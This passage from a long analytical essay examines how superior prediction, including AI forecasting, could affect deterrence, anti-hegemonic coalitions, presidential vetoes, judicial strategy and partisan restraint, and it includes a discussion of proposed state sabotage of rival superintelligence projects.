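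Ambiguity is more protective in a 2008 model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström. As Jelnov and colleagues describe it, one kind of strong state in this model will attack a weak state that has no bomb but will leave it alone if it may have one. A weak state can then deter an attack by refusing inspection, without building anything. Uncertainty makes it less likely to build, while accurate intelligence would expose the bluff and give it a stronger reason to get a real bomb. In the model of Jelnov and colleagues, by contrast, less accurate intelligence can make building far more likely, as in the example where precision falls from 95 to 80 per cent.

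A suspected bomb invites an attack if it is only half finished, since the attacker can still destroy it safely, but is more likely to deter one if it might already be usable. Saddam Hussein's suspected weapons seem to have had both effects. He wanted Iran to suspect that he had them, but the same suspicion in Washington put him in danger.

### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

A large lead in prediction would be a shift in power. In the earlier illustration of a disputed province, a challenger that gained perfect foresight raised the defender's average loss from 0.22 to 0.5 of the province's value. A defender that expected this would gain by destroying the forecasting system first, if its losses from doing so were less than 0.28 of that value. The challenger could promise not to use its forecasts in their disputes, but nobody could check whether a particular demand had been based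 on one.

The same reasoning applies to AI more generally. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's two causes of war to analyse a race for artificial superintelligence, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops it. A state with a decisive lead could not convincingly promise to share the benefits or to leave its rivals independent.

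*Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence to contain this danger. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each major power would expect its rivals to sabotage any of its AI projects that looked likely to give it dominance. The sabotage could start with covert interference in a model's training and escalate to cyberattacks or, in the extreme, missile strikes on data centres.

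A threat to sabotage a dangerous project avoids one weakness of nuclear retaliation. A leader may gain nothing by retaliating after her country has been destroyed, but she removes the danger if she sabotages the project in time. A good predictor could therefore expect her to carry out the sabotage threat. This threat is closer to deterrence by denial than to deterrence by punishment, because it works by making the project likely to fail.

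The proposal requires each side to be able to tell how close a rival's project is to superintelligence, where the computing is done, and whether sabotage has stopped the project or only delayed it. The rival must also know that others can see all this. Debs and Monteiro's result that visible investments lead to peace applies only if these conditions roughly hold.

Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that they do. In her essay for Perry World House, she argues that a state cannot easily make a clear threat against a capability that nobody can yet describe, and that there may be no reliable signs when a rival is near the decisive point. The proposal also treats superintelligence as something a state either has or lacks, although progress may be gradual, and assumes that a state that develops it will be able to put it to effective military use.

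She also suggests that the prize may be too valuable for any threat to work. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 1,000, the project costs 50 and sabotage succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The project's expected value is then 100, twice its cost, so the state goes ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter it. A more valuable prize also raises the critical precision in the model of Jelnov and colleagues. If a state values the prize at 1, being left alone without it at 0.02 and being attacked without it at 0.01, the critical precision is about 98 per cent. Intelligence on a vaguely defined software project seems unlikely to be that precise, which suggests that a state might be sabotaged over an AI project it was not pursuing.

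Lonergan sees more promise in threatening the power supplies, data centres and advanced chips that AI development needs, and in deterring particular military uses of AI rather than its development. She also expects better predictions of an adversary's behaviour to help deterrence, provided that the systems are reliable, because deterrence often fails through uncertainty and misperception. This is plausible for wars that begin with a misjudgement, but better predictions would not deter state B in the first example, which attacked because it understood its rival perfectly.

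A state could try to reassure its rivals by inviting inspectors, as the weak state can in the model. But inspectors who learned enough about an AI project to judge how close it was to superintelligence might also learn how to copy it, so the state might rather risk sabotage than let them in. Private companies also do much of the work, and Lonergan notes that their interests may differ from those of the governments making the threats.

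## Coalitions against a state that can foresee them

A state that fears a rival's growing strength can look for allies instead of attacking. Balance-of-power theory predicts that weaker states will do this, but a coalition works only if enough members take part. A strong state that could foresee which neighbours would join, and what would keep each of them out, might be able to deal with them one at a time.

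### Uncertainty and the number of great powers

Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential writers on international politics after 1945, thought that uncertainty undermined the balance of power. No government can measure power exactly, so each wants a margin of safety in case it has underestimated its rival. Suppose two states of strength 10 each want to be 20 per cent stronger than the other. They cannot both be ahead, so they keep building. If one reaches 12, the other needs 14.4, and the first then needs 17.3.

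If only one of them could measure power exactly, it could match its rival without a margin. The race would slow but not stop, because the other state would still want to be 20 per cent ahead. The better-informed state would also know when it was strong enough to attack.

Much of the uncertainty about a coalition concerns its members' choices, which an enemy can't learn by counting their weapons.

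Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that a world of many powers is more stable than a world of two. Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, summarizes their two reasons. With many powers, an enemy on one issue may be an ally on another, so hostility is less likely to harden. Each state also has to divide its attention, which makes an arms race with any particular rival less likely. With five powers, each can give each of the other four only a quarter of its attention on average.

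The political scientist Kenneth Waltz replied that divided attention leads to miscalculation. He thought a world with two great powers was safer, and the Cold War was his main example. Second-strike forces deterred the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other, and both were strong enough to restrain their own allies. The United States restrained Britain and France in 1956, when they tried to seize the Suez Canal.

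If only one of many powers gained foresight, the protection that Deutsch and Singer described would weaken. A forecasting system might follow four rivals almost as easily as one, while the other governments' attention stayed divided. The predictor would also see how to keep its rivals apart by using the disputes that prevent two hostile blocs from forming. On Waltz's view, the predictor would start fewer wars by mistake. But it would also lose the fear of miscalculating that had sometimes held it back. Foresight about coalitions would matter less in a world of two powers, because neither depends much on its allies.

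Wayman tested both sides' arguments on data from 1816 to 1965 and found some support for each. In the twentieth century, wars were smaller when power was concentrated in two states, as Waltz would expect, but war was more likely when countries had clustered into two hostile alliances, as Deutsch and Singer would expect. The finding about power also held for the nineteenth century, but the one about alliances apparently did not. These are correlations from a small group of great powers, so they are weak evidence about cause and effect.

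### Buying off one neighbour

In this invented example, a state of strength 5 faces three neighbours, each of strength 2, so only all three together outweigh it. To stay neutral, the neighbours would accept no less than 1, 2 and 6 respectively, which is what each would lose if the coalition failed. Breaking up the coalition is worth 8 to the strong state.

A strong state that can predict its neighbours knows which one is cheapest. It privately pays that neighbour 1, the coalition fails, and the state gains 7. Without this foresight, the state might know the three prices but not which neighbour has which, and have time for only one private offer. It would then have to offer 6 to be sure of success, for a gain of 2. Offering 2 is better on average, because two of the three neighbours would accept, giving an average gain of 4. Foresight therefore adds 3 to the state's average gain and removes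 a one-in-three chance that the coalition survives.

But a strong state can often divide its neighbours without being able to predict them. In this example, it could do nearly as well by publicly offering to pay the first neighbour that declares itself neutral, and raising the offer until one accepts. The cheapest neighbour might accept at 1, or wait until the offer is just below 2 if it knows the others' prices. Either way, the strong state gains at least 6, so foresight is worth at most 1 to it.

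An open offer does warn the neighbours while they can still respond. The neighbour with 6 to lose could promise 2 to the cheapest and 1 to the other, payable only if the coalition holds. Each would then have 3 to lose, so the strong state would have to pay 3 to win one over. The neighbours can't raise the price further, because they have only 9 to lose between them and the strong state needs just one of them.

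If breaking up the coalition were worth only 2.5 to the strong state, this arrangement would defeat an open offer. A predictor that acted before the neighbours had agreed on the arrangement would still gain 1.5. There would also be no neighbour that had refused an offer and could warn the others. The predictor's advantage over a state that makes open offers comes mostly from speed and secrecy.

All this assumes that a neighbour will accept a small payment to stay neutral. A neighbour that expects the strong state to defeat the other two and then attack it may demand far more than 1, or refuse any sum. A strong state that predicts well would know which neighbours thought that far ahead.

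### Free-riding and divide-and-rule

The coalition in the illustration needs all three neighbours, so none of them can leave the fighting to the others. If a fourth neighbour of strength 2 joins them, any three are enough, and each can hope to free-ride by staying at home while the other three fight. If two of the four try this, the coalition fails. However, the fourth member also makes the coalition harder to break up, because if all four are willing to fight, the strong state has to buy off two of them instead of one. If the fourth neighbour's price is 3, the cheapest pair costs 3, whereas the cheapest single neighbour costs 1.

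*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) discusses several obstacles to balancing, including free-riding. States far from a threat may leave the work of opposing it to its neighbors, which may submit rather than risk destruction. Governments may also be unsure which state is the main threat. If several states want to dominate, opposing one can help another. A state may also side with a stronger but distant power against a weaker neighbor.

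A strong state can exploit these difficulties by rewarding some neighbours for standing aside, or by stirring up their quarrels with one another. Wayman gives the example of the Soviet Union, which supplied arms for use against Israel to Arab governments that disliked communism, and so won influence with them.

Doubt alone can also break up a coalition. Suppose a neighbour saves 2 if the coalition holds, but loses 10 if it joins and either of the other two does not. If it thinks the other two decide independently and are each 95 per cent reliable, it should join. At 90 per cent, it should stay neutral. A predictor that knew a neighbour was close to this threshold might not need to pay it anything, because a rumour that another member was wavering could be enough to keep it out.

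### How often balancing has failed

Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory comes from modern Europe. Nine scholars looked beyond it in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and in the book by Kaufman and colleagues. The book's eight case studies include the Assyrian empire, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China and the Americas before and after Columbus. According to the book's introduction, the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance", meaning that one state came to dominate the rest.

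Coalitions may have formed in some of these cases and lost, so the researchers examined how states behaved as well as who won. They counted an alliance as balancing only if it was meant to check the state that might dominate the whole system. They did not count a state as balancing if it joined the strongest power against a local enemy.

China before 221 BC is the case closest to the illustration. The state of Qin conquered its rivals one after another, although they had repeatedly allied against it. According to the traditional account, an adviser told Qin's king that spending 300,000 pieces of gold on bribes to his rivals' ministers would be enough to disrupt the rivals' plans. Victoria Hui, who wrote the book's chapter on China, emphasises how a rising power can exploit its opponents' difficulties in combining against it. Qin did this without any unusual ability to predict its rivals.

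A 2019 article on Oxford University Press's blog uses Qin's victory to argue against generalising from Europe. China later broke up into rival states several times, sometimes for centuries, so the article overstates its case when it adds that the region never returned to a struggle among many states.

These cases may be a poor guide to the present. In farming societies, a state that conquered land became richer and stronger more or less automatically, so it gained more from conquest than states usually do today. Europe may also have avoided domination partly because new great powers, above all Russia and the United States, entered its politics from outside, which cannot happen in a worldwide system.

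Coalitions seem to do better when there are only three great powers. Motin (2024) argues in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest, though he also thinks such systems are more warlike than others. Neither of the weaker powers can leave the balancing to another state. A predictor would need to win over only one of them, but that one might demand very large concessions, since it could soon face the predictor alone.

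*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a review of four books by the political scientist Daniel Nexon, concludes that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory. A weaker version might hold if it claimed only that states face pressure to balance, not that a balance will result. This implies that coalitions have often failed against states with no special foresight, so balancing was already unreliable without an opponent that could predict it.

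### What the other states can do

The neighbours could make their help automatic before the strong state approaches any of them. If each would lose more than 7 by leaving their pact, even the one willing to accept the least would want more than 8 to stay neutral, which is more than the coalition's failure is worth to the strong state. The penalty for leaving might be the loss of trade or of shared military bases. Stationing tripwire forces in one another's territory would also help.

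The North Atlantic Treaty lets each member decide how to help an ally under attack, so a state that predicts well can try to foresee what each member will do. At the other extreme, small republics can form a confederation and fight as one state, although their leaders may still disagree about who should pay.

An automatic obligation can also drag allies into a war they don't want. In 1914 Germany felt surrounded and had only one major ally in Europe, so it gave Austria-Hungary a "blank cheque" in its dispute with Serbia. Wayman compares this to the start of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC, when each side felt unable to let a valuable friend lose a quarrel. A predictor might provoke such an ally on purpose, or work out what would trigger the pact and stop just short of it.

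If the neighbours shared forecasts, they could find out which of them was most likely to be bought and compensate it in advance. In the illustration, the lowest price at which the strong state could buy one of them then rises from 1 to 3. Each neighbour has a reason to exaggerate how tempted it is, because the most tempted gets the most compensation, and a common forecast would make such claims easier to check. But the members would have to let their allies study them closely, and if a forecast leaked, the strong state would learn whom to approach.

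The neighbours could also treat foresight itself as a threat. In the illustration, the state's strength is 5 with or without foresight, so neighbours that look only at its army may respond too late. They could form a coalition when it starts to build a forecasting system, and deny it the computer chips it needs or data about themselves. They could also build their own systems. Balance-of-power theorists expect states to copy a leading power's technology, and the low price of good forecasts should make this easier.

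Governments may find it hard to tell which state to combine against, however, because a predictor has reason to hide how much it can foresee, and several states may be building predictive systems at once. A permanent alliance against one of them would also create hostile blocs, which Wayman found were associated with more frequent wars in the twentieth century. And a state that foresaw the alliance might act before the alliance was ready.

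### Confidence in winning

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that uncertainty should restrain bids for dominance, because no state can be justifiably confident of winning a race for advanced AI. Experts disagree about what present systems can do, and progress becomes faster and harder to predict as AI automates more of its own development. Even a technical lead may not bring victory, since new weapons have often performed unexpectedly in war.

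Governments also don't know how much their rivals know, so a state that thinks it has a secret lead may have already lost it. Drexler cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023.

Such doubts could restrain a government. In an invented example, a government that values dominance at 100 and would lose 300 if it failed should try only if it is more than 75 per cent sure of success. Morgenthau thought that uncertainty made states want more power, but the two arguments are compatible. A government that is only 50 per cent sure of winning should not make the attempt, yet it may still build up its strength in case a rival does. Drexler's argument is therefore stronger against trying to dominate others than against joining the race.

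The restraint also depends on governments recognising how little they know. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2025) doubts that AI will help them do so in nuclear crises. Waltz believed that nuclear weapons kept the peace because governments could easily work out what a rival could do to them. Zatsepina expects AI to make such judgements harder, because its reasoning is opaque and its data on nuclear crises are incomplete. States also understand deterrence differently, so their AI systems may misread one another's signals. Her argument is conceptual and rests largely on Russian military doctrine, so it doesn't show how large the risk is. A government that trusted such an AI system could, for example, be 90 per cent sure of winning when it should be no more than 50 per cent sure.

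Drexler does not rule out one side eventually taking a clear lead. He thinks this would be dangerous in itself, because a state that believed it was losing might take extreme measures, such as setting off a nuclear explosion high above the leading state's coast, which could destroy the electronics in its data centres without directly killing anyone. He would prefer agreements that let states verify limits on one another's weapons without revealing how the weapons work. Such checks would reduce some uncertainties while leaving each side unsure that it could win.

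## Vetoes and courts when the other branch knows what they will accept

If the other branches can predict a president or the judges well, they know how much each will accept, but they can't take away the power to refuse. A president can veto bills for as long as he is in office, and judges have a similar power over laws and executive orders. In a coalition of states, by contrast, a strong state may be able to bribe a neighbour to leave.

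### Checks that leave no trace

The political scientist Carl Friedrich formulated the "rule of anticipated reactions" in the 1930s and returned to it in a chapter of *Man and His Government* (1963). The power behind an anticipated reaction is hard to measure because the reaction may never happen. If a president never vetoes anything, Congress may be writing its bills to suit him, or he may be too weak to oppose Congress.

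Spending bills can help show whether Congress anticipates vetoes or ignores them. If the two sides can't agree on a new bill, spending usually stays at or falls to a lower level. A president who wants to spend less than Congress can therefore gain from a veto threat, while one who wants to spend more has little to threaten with. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, describe a 1988 study in which Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins found that presidents had a strong influence on spending when they wanted cuts and much less when they wanted increases. This difference would be hard to explain if Congress were ignoring the veto.

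### A bill the president will only just sign

Most research on vetoes starts from a 1978 model by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, in which one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it. The political scientist Charles Cameron and others applied it to presidents. Suppose a programme now costs $1 billion a year and Congress wants to spend $10 billion. Each side prefers whatever is closer to its own goal, and we assume for now that Congress can't override a veto. A president who wants to spend $4 billion is $3 billion away from the current level, so he will accept anything up to $7 billion. A president who wants to spend $2 billion will accept anything up to $3 billion.

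If Congress knows which president it faces, it passes a bill he will sign, for 7 or for 3 depending on the president, so there are no vetoes. But a president who wants 4 and gets 7 is no better off than he was at 1, because both are 3 away from what he wants.

Now suppose Congress knows only that there is a 30% chance the president wants 4. If it proposes 7, he will probably veto the bill, and the outcome will be 7.2 away from Congress's goal on average. If it proposes 3, either type of president will sign, and the outcome will be 7 away. Congress therefore proposes 3, and a president who wants 4 gets a law only 1 away from his ideal. Congress's uncertainty protects him, much as uncertainty protected the defender of the province from a challenger that feared war.

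In general, Congress takes the gamble only if the probability of facing the tougher president is below

(*m* − *e*) / (*m* − *q*),

where *m* is what the more moderate president wants, *e* is what the tougher one wants and *q* is the status quo. Here that is ⅔. If there were four chances in ten that the president wanted 4, Congress would propose 7 and face a veto 60 per cent of the time. The moderate president would get nothing out of its uncertainty, so he would have nothing to lose from its foresight.

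The next table returns to three chances in ten and adds forecasts that are usually right.

| What Congress knows | Chance of a veto | Congress's average distance from its goal | Average distance from his goal for a president who wants 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the odds | 0% | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| A forecast that is right 80% of the time | 14% | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| A forecast that is right 95% of the time | 3.5% | 5.9 | 2.9 |
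| Exactly what he wants | 0% | 5.8 | 3.0 |

An imperfect forecast causes vetoes that didn't happen when Congress knew only the odds, because it leads Congress to propose 7 and is sometimes wrong. Even a fairly weak forecast can have this effect, since with these numbers Congress should act on any forecast that is right more than about 54 per cent of the time.

A legislature with no foresight does worse than any of these. *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (Miller 2017) compares legislatures that look ahead with ones that pass the bill they like best. In the example, a Congress without foresight would pass 10, and either president would veto it. Spending would stay at 1, although Congress and a president who wants 4 would both prefer 5. A legislature that looks ahead passes fewer bills but changes policy more often, because it is willing to compromise. It also keeps nearly all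 the gain, because it makes the offer.

Overrides weaken the president further. In the United States, two-thirds of each chamber can pass a bill over his veto. If the legislator whose vote would decide an override wants 5, she prefers any bill up to 9 over the status quo, so Congress can enact 9 even if the president vetoes it.

### Threats, second chances and commitments

Congress can't learn much from a president's claim about what he will accept, because a president who wants 4 would gain by claiming to want 2. Cameron and McCarty review a model by Steven Matthews in which veto threats still convey a little information, because a president who is happy with what Congress wants has no reason to make one. Congress therefore concedes more to a president who threatens. A threat would not change its offer if it could already foresee which bills he would sign.

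Presidents often threaten vetoes. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* reports that over three-quarters of 844 authorization bills that presidents threatened between 1985 and 2016 failed to get through Congress, compared with 58 per cent of unthreatened bills that had passed one chamber. Presidents presumably threaten the more controversial bills, so the threats themselves may account for only part of the difference.

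A second chance also helps the president, as long as Congress is unsure what he wants. Suppose a vetoed bill has an even chance of coming back in a milder form. If a president who wants 4 vetoes the first bill, Congress may conclude that he wants 2 and offer 3. To get him to sign the first bill, Congress must therefore offer no more than 6. In more general versions, some presidents veto a bill they prefer to the status quo because they hope to get a better one. This advantage disappears with complete information. David Primo showed that Congress then makes the same offer regardless of the number of rounds or how patient the two sides are, so the president gets 7 again.

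A president who could bind himself would do much better. If he could convince Congress that he would veto anything except 4, it would pass 4, because it prefers 4 to 1. Miller calls this seizing the first-mover advantage. It works for the same reason as throwing out the steering wheel in Chicken, and Congress's foresight helps the president. He could bind himself by making a public promise that voters would punish him for breaking. McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, discuss Daniel Ingberman and Dennis Yao's model of this.

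### How often presidents use the veto

Presidents vetoed 2,597 bills between 1789 and the start of Donald Trump's second term, according to the U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump*. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* (2019) counts 111 overrides up to July 2019, or 4.3 per cent. That rate understates how often Congress overrides ordinary vetoes, because the total includes pocket vetoes. A president makes a pocket veto by leaving a bill unsigned after Congress adjourns, and Congress can't override it. McCarty and Poole give an override rate of 7 per cent for ordinary vetoes up to 1992.

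The 93 per cent success rate for vetoes overstates how often presidents get their way, because they often sign bills they dislike when they expect to lose an override vote, and those bills don't count as defeats. The veto power can also matter when presidents rarely use it. Brookings cites Cameron's count of only 25 vetoes per 1,000 public bills after the Second World War. In the model with perfect foresight, there would be no vetoes, but the president would still have kept Congress from getting 10.

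Cameron's tests focused on cases where the president and Congress had reason to disagree. According to adambrown.info's *Cameron*, a summary of his book *Veto Bargaining* (2000), presidents vetoed 20 per cent of landmark bills when another party controlled Congress. Congress made some concession in 80 per cent of the vetoed bills it passed again. This fits the account in which Congress is unsure what the president will accept and finds out by passing bills.

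McCarty and Poole compared the positions of presidents, legislators and bills from 1961 to 1986. They found strong evidence for the basic structure of the model but rejected several of its predictions, perhaps because presidents also influence what Congress proposes or because Congress is not fully informed. The positions were estimated from roll-call votes, and Cameron and McCarty note that researchers in this area often have difficulty placing the status quo on the same scale.

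### Vetoes that everyone saw coming

If vetoes come from uncertainty, they should surprise people. John Gilmour tested this in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes* by reading newspaper coverage from when Congress gave final approval to bills that the president later vetoed. He covered six Congresses between 1987 and 2000, all with a president from the other party. Leaving out minor bills, he counted 30 vetoes that reporters had described as sure, 17 that the president had threatened and only 13 that were uncertain. The other 18 were surprises or involved bills with enough support for an override.

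He also checked whether reporters were too quick to predict vetoes. Of 86 fairly important bills that became law in the same Congresses, reporters had called none a sure veto, and only one had passed under a veto threat. So when Congress passed the bills that were vetoed, it apparently knew very well what the president would do.

Gilmour argues that many of these vetoes happened because Congress wanted them. Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty had modelled such "blame-game" vetoes, in which Congress sends the president a popular bill so that voters will see him reject it. For example, a Democratic Congress sent the Family and Medical Leave Act to President George H. W. Bush shortly before the 1992 election, although he had publicly opposed it and Congress had no chance of overriding his veto. The Democrats campaigned on the veto, won the presidency and passed the law in 1993.

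Cameron had found only five clear blame-game vetoes between 1945 and 1992, but he counted only prominent vetoes that came before a presidential election and led to a hopeless override attempt. Gilmour's standard was looser, and he classified the bills himself. His test is also weak because the president had usually announced what he would do by the day of final passage. Congress may have been uncertain while writing the bill and then found it awkward to retreat. Gilmour himself thinks that several of the sure vetoes of 1995 and 1996 happened because Republicans had overestimated their power to force the president to sign.

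Cameron later gave staged conflict more weight. In *New Directions in Veto Bargaining*, Cameron and Gibson (2020) looked at failed attempts to override vetoes between 1975 and 2018. If both sides were bargaining seriously, those votes should have been close. But 24 of 40 failures in the House and 10 of 22 in the Senate fell short by more than a tenth of the votes needed. Cameron and Gibson suggest that politicians also want to prove their dedication to their party's most committed supporters. That would explain why House Republicans voted 54 times in four years to repeal all or part of President Obama's health-care law.

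Foresight would keep Congress from provoking vetoes by accident, but it could make it easier to provoke them deliberately, because Congress would know exactly which bill the president was sure to reject. Groseclose and McCarty's model requires voters, not Congress, to be uncertain about the president. If voters could predict him as well as Congress can, they would learn nothing new from a blame-game veto.

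### Courts that expect Congress to overrule them

A court that interprets a law also has to think about what the legislature will do next. Suppose judges can set the policy anywhere on the line, and Congress wants 10 while the president wants 4. Congress and the president can replace the ruling with a new law if they agree on one. Any ruling between 4 and 10 will stand, because any change would make one of them worse off.

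Suppose the judges want a policy of 1 on a numerical scale. If they rule for 1, Congress can pass 7, which the president will just accept. If they rule for 4, he will veto any increase. Judges who foresee this choose 4, which leaves the policy 3 away from their goal instead of 6. Predicting the politicians helps the judges because they move first and the politicians react.

Congress reversed a ruling in this way in 2009. Two years earlier, in a case brought by Lilly Ledbetter, the Supreme Court had made it harder for workers to sue over pay discrimination that began long before. The House passed a bill to undo the ruling, but it stalled in the Senate, and President George W. Bush had threatened to veto it. After the 2008 election, Congress passed a new version and President Obama signed it. Even if the judges had perfectly predicted what the politicians of 2007 would do, they would have wrongly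 concluded that their ruling was safe, because different politicians were in office by 2009.

Political scientists disagree about whether judges adjust their rulings like this. Pablo Spiller and Rafael Gely found in 1992 that the Supreme Court's decisions on labour relations responded to the preferences of Congress. Jeffrey Segal studied the justices' votes in a wider range of statutory cases and concluded in 1997 that they almost always voted for the outcomes they wanted. Mario Bergara, Barak Richman and Spiller reanalysed Segal's data with a different method in 2003 and found that Congress did constrain the justices.

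The dispute is hard to settle partly because strategic and sincere judges usually do the same thing. In the example, judges who want 6 will rule for 6 whether or not they are thinking about Congress. Strategic and sincere judges rule differently only if they want less than 4 or more than 10, and researchers have to estimate those limits. The justices also choose most of their cases, so they may avoid cases where they would have to give way. Anna Harvey and Barry Friedman tried to avoid this problem in 2006 by studying all the laws Congress had passed over a period, including those the Court never reviewed. They found signs that the justices were more reluctant to strike down laws when Congress was hostile to their views.

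Congress can't reverse a constitutional ruling with an ordinary law, so in constitutional cases judges have something like the president's veto. If Congress can predict the judges, it will write laws they will only just uphold. To do this, it needs to know only the judges' own views if Segal is right. If Spiller is right, it also needs to know what they expect Congress to do, but it may be able to change their rulings by appearing more determined.

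### Executive action at the edge of tolerance

A president who issues an executive order moves first, and the other branches have to respond. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has generally been able to cancel an executive action only by passing a measure that he can veto. He can therefore protect an order with the support of just over a third of either chamber. In 2019 Congress passed one measure to end President Trump's declaration of a national emergency and another to withdraw American forces from the conflict in Yemen. He vetoed both, and Congress failed to override either veto.

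Suppose a programme stands at 1, the president wants 9, Congress wants 3 and the legislator who would decide an override wants 5. If the president orders 9, the legislator will help Congress replace the order with 3. If he orders 5, she will oppose any change, so a president who can predict her will choose 5.

He must also get the order past the courts. Suppose they will strike down any order above a limit, returning the programme to 1, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the limit is 3 and a 40 per cent chance that it is 5. Ordering 5 would give an average result of 2.6, so he does better to order 3, which the courts would allow in either case. He therefore orders 3 even when the judges would have allowed 5. If he could predict their limit, he would order 5 whenever they would allow it and 3 otherwise, raising the average result to 3.8. The courts could still strike down an order above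 their limit, but they would no longer deter him from ordering as much as it allows.

A government that cannot predict the courts may have to learn by trial and error what they will accept. In 2017 lower courts blocked much of President Trump's first ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries and then much of a revised version. The Supreme Court upheld a third version in 2018. If the administration had been able to predict the justices, it might have started with something like the third version, although the review it carried out in the meantime probably helped its case.

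A president may also act when he expects to lose, because a check that works slowly may not deter him. In June 2021 Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the government would need a new law to extend its pandemic ban on evictions beyond July. President Biden's administration issued a new ban in August anyway. Biden acknowledged that it might well fail in court but said that it would give tenants more time, and the Supreme Court blocked it about three weeks later. The administration faced no penalty for losing, so expecting defeat gave it little reason to hold back.

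### What a veto holder can still do

In the first example, Congress can't get 10 without an override, however well it predicts the president. His veto still limits the bill to 7 or 3. But he can no longer surprise Congress, so it loses the caution that led it to offer a moderate president 3.

A president can benefit from vetoing a bill when Congress does not expect it. In December 2025 President Trump vetoed a bill to help pay for a water pipeline in Colorado and another that gave a Florida tribe more control over land in the Everglades. Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump* records that both had passed without a recorded vote in either chamber. The White House had not threatened to veto them, and AP's *House refuses to override Trump veto of clean water project in Colorado* reports that his attack on the bills surprised their sponsors. The vetoes in effect punished people who had opposed him on other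 matters. The pipeline's sponsor, for example, had defied him over the release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

Reuters' *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes* quotes Colorado lawmakers warning that "no bill is safe" if the veto stood. A Congress that had foreseen the vetoes could have put the two projects into a larger bill that the president badly wanted, and it would have known which other bills were safe. But it would also have needed to predict how its own members would vote. Only 35 Republicans voted to override the veto of the pipeline bill, which had passed without opposition.

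The president can also refuse bills that leave him hardly better off. If he wants 4 and gets a bill for 7, he loses nothing by vetoing it. If he vetoes such bills more than one time in three, Congress would do better to offer him 5, which he always signs. To stop Congress from offering 6 instead, he would have to veto 6 more than one time in five, even though he prefers it to the status quo, and Congress would have to believe that he would do this.

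Experiments suggest that people may be stubborn enough to turn down an offer that would leave them better off. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can only accept or reject the split. Cameron and McCarty note that people often reject stingy offers, and that proposers tend to offer more than a simple model predicts. These results may not apply to presidents, who have advisers and much more at stake, and Cameron and McCarty knew of little or no experimental work on vetoes themselves. Still, Congress would have to take a president's pride into account to predict him well.

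A constitution can protect the president more reliably by letting him change bills. Miller considers an item veto, which lets an executive strike out parts of a bill and sign the rest. If the president in the example could cut the spending to any level between 1 and whatever Congress passed, he would cut it to 4. Even if Congress foresaw this perfectly, it could do no better than pass 10 and let him cut it, because it prefers 4 to 1. Most American governors have an item veto over spending, but the Supreme Court struck down a federal version in 1998.

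## Restraint between parties that cannot tell who will govern next

A veto or an independent court restrains a government only if the party in power leaves it in place. A party with a large enough majority can add judges, cut the court's budget or change how it appoints judges, and many governments have done so. Political scientists have asked why any governing party would put up with judges who can rule against it.

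The most common explanation for this restraint is political insurance, meaning that rulers accept limits on their power because they may soon need protection from their successors. *Judges and Politicians*, a chapter by the political scientist Maria Popova, credits the term to Tom Ginsburg, who used the idea to explain the rise of constitutional review in East Asia. Independent courts will block some of the rulers' own plans while they govern, so a party that expects to stay in office has little reason to accept such limits. J. Mark Ramseyer argued that Japan's courts had little independence because the Liberal Democratic Party did not fear going into opposition.

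### A game of mutual restraint

In this invented example, two parties compete for office, and the one that governs can abuse its power, for instance by having its opponents prosecuted. Abuse gains the governing party 1 and costs the other party 3. Both parties value the next period 0.9 times as much as the current one. They hold back as long as neither has ever abused its power, but after a single abuse, whichever party governs will always abuse its power.

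Let *p* be the incumbent's chance of governing in each later period. Once restraint has ended, a later period is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, to it on average. All the later periods together count nine times as much as this one, so abuse is worth

1 + 9(4*p* − 3) = 36*p* − 26,

while restraint is worth 0. Restraint therefore pays only if *p* is at most about 0.72. The other party will make the same calculation when it governs, so restraint can last only if each party's chance is between about 0.28 and 0.72.

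Suppose neither party knows which of them voters will favour in the coming years, so each puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent. Abusing its power would leave the incumbent 8 worse off, so it holds back. Then the incumbent learns from a better forecast that its chance is 95 per cent. Abuse would now leave it 8.2 better off, so it stops holding back. A forecast of 75 per cent would have been enough. Even without forecasts, a party that keeps winning will eventually conclude that its chance is high.

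A forecast that clearly favours one party can end restraint on both sides. Suppose it gives the incumbent only a 5 per cent chance of governing next. The incumbent would lose 24.2 in a cycle of abuse, but if the other party has seen the forecast too, that party will gain 8.2 by abusing its power as soon as it takes office, whatever the incumbent does now. The incumbent therefore gains nothing by holding back and may as well take the gain of 1 while it can.

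A party that expects to lose needs protection that will outlast its time in office. A court that blocks abuse by either party would spare it a loss of 25.2, so the party would accept considerable inconvenience now for such a court. The court will survive only if the next government would lose more than 8.2 by removing it, perhaps in votes. A party that foresees defeat may therefore stop relying on its rival's restraint and start strengthening the courts.

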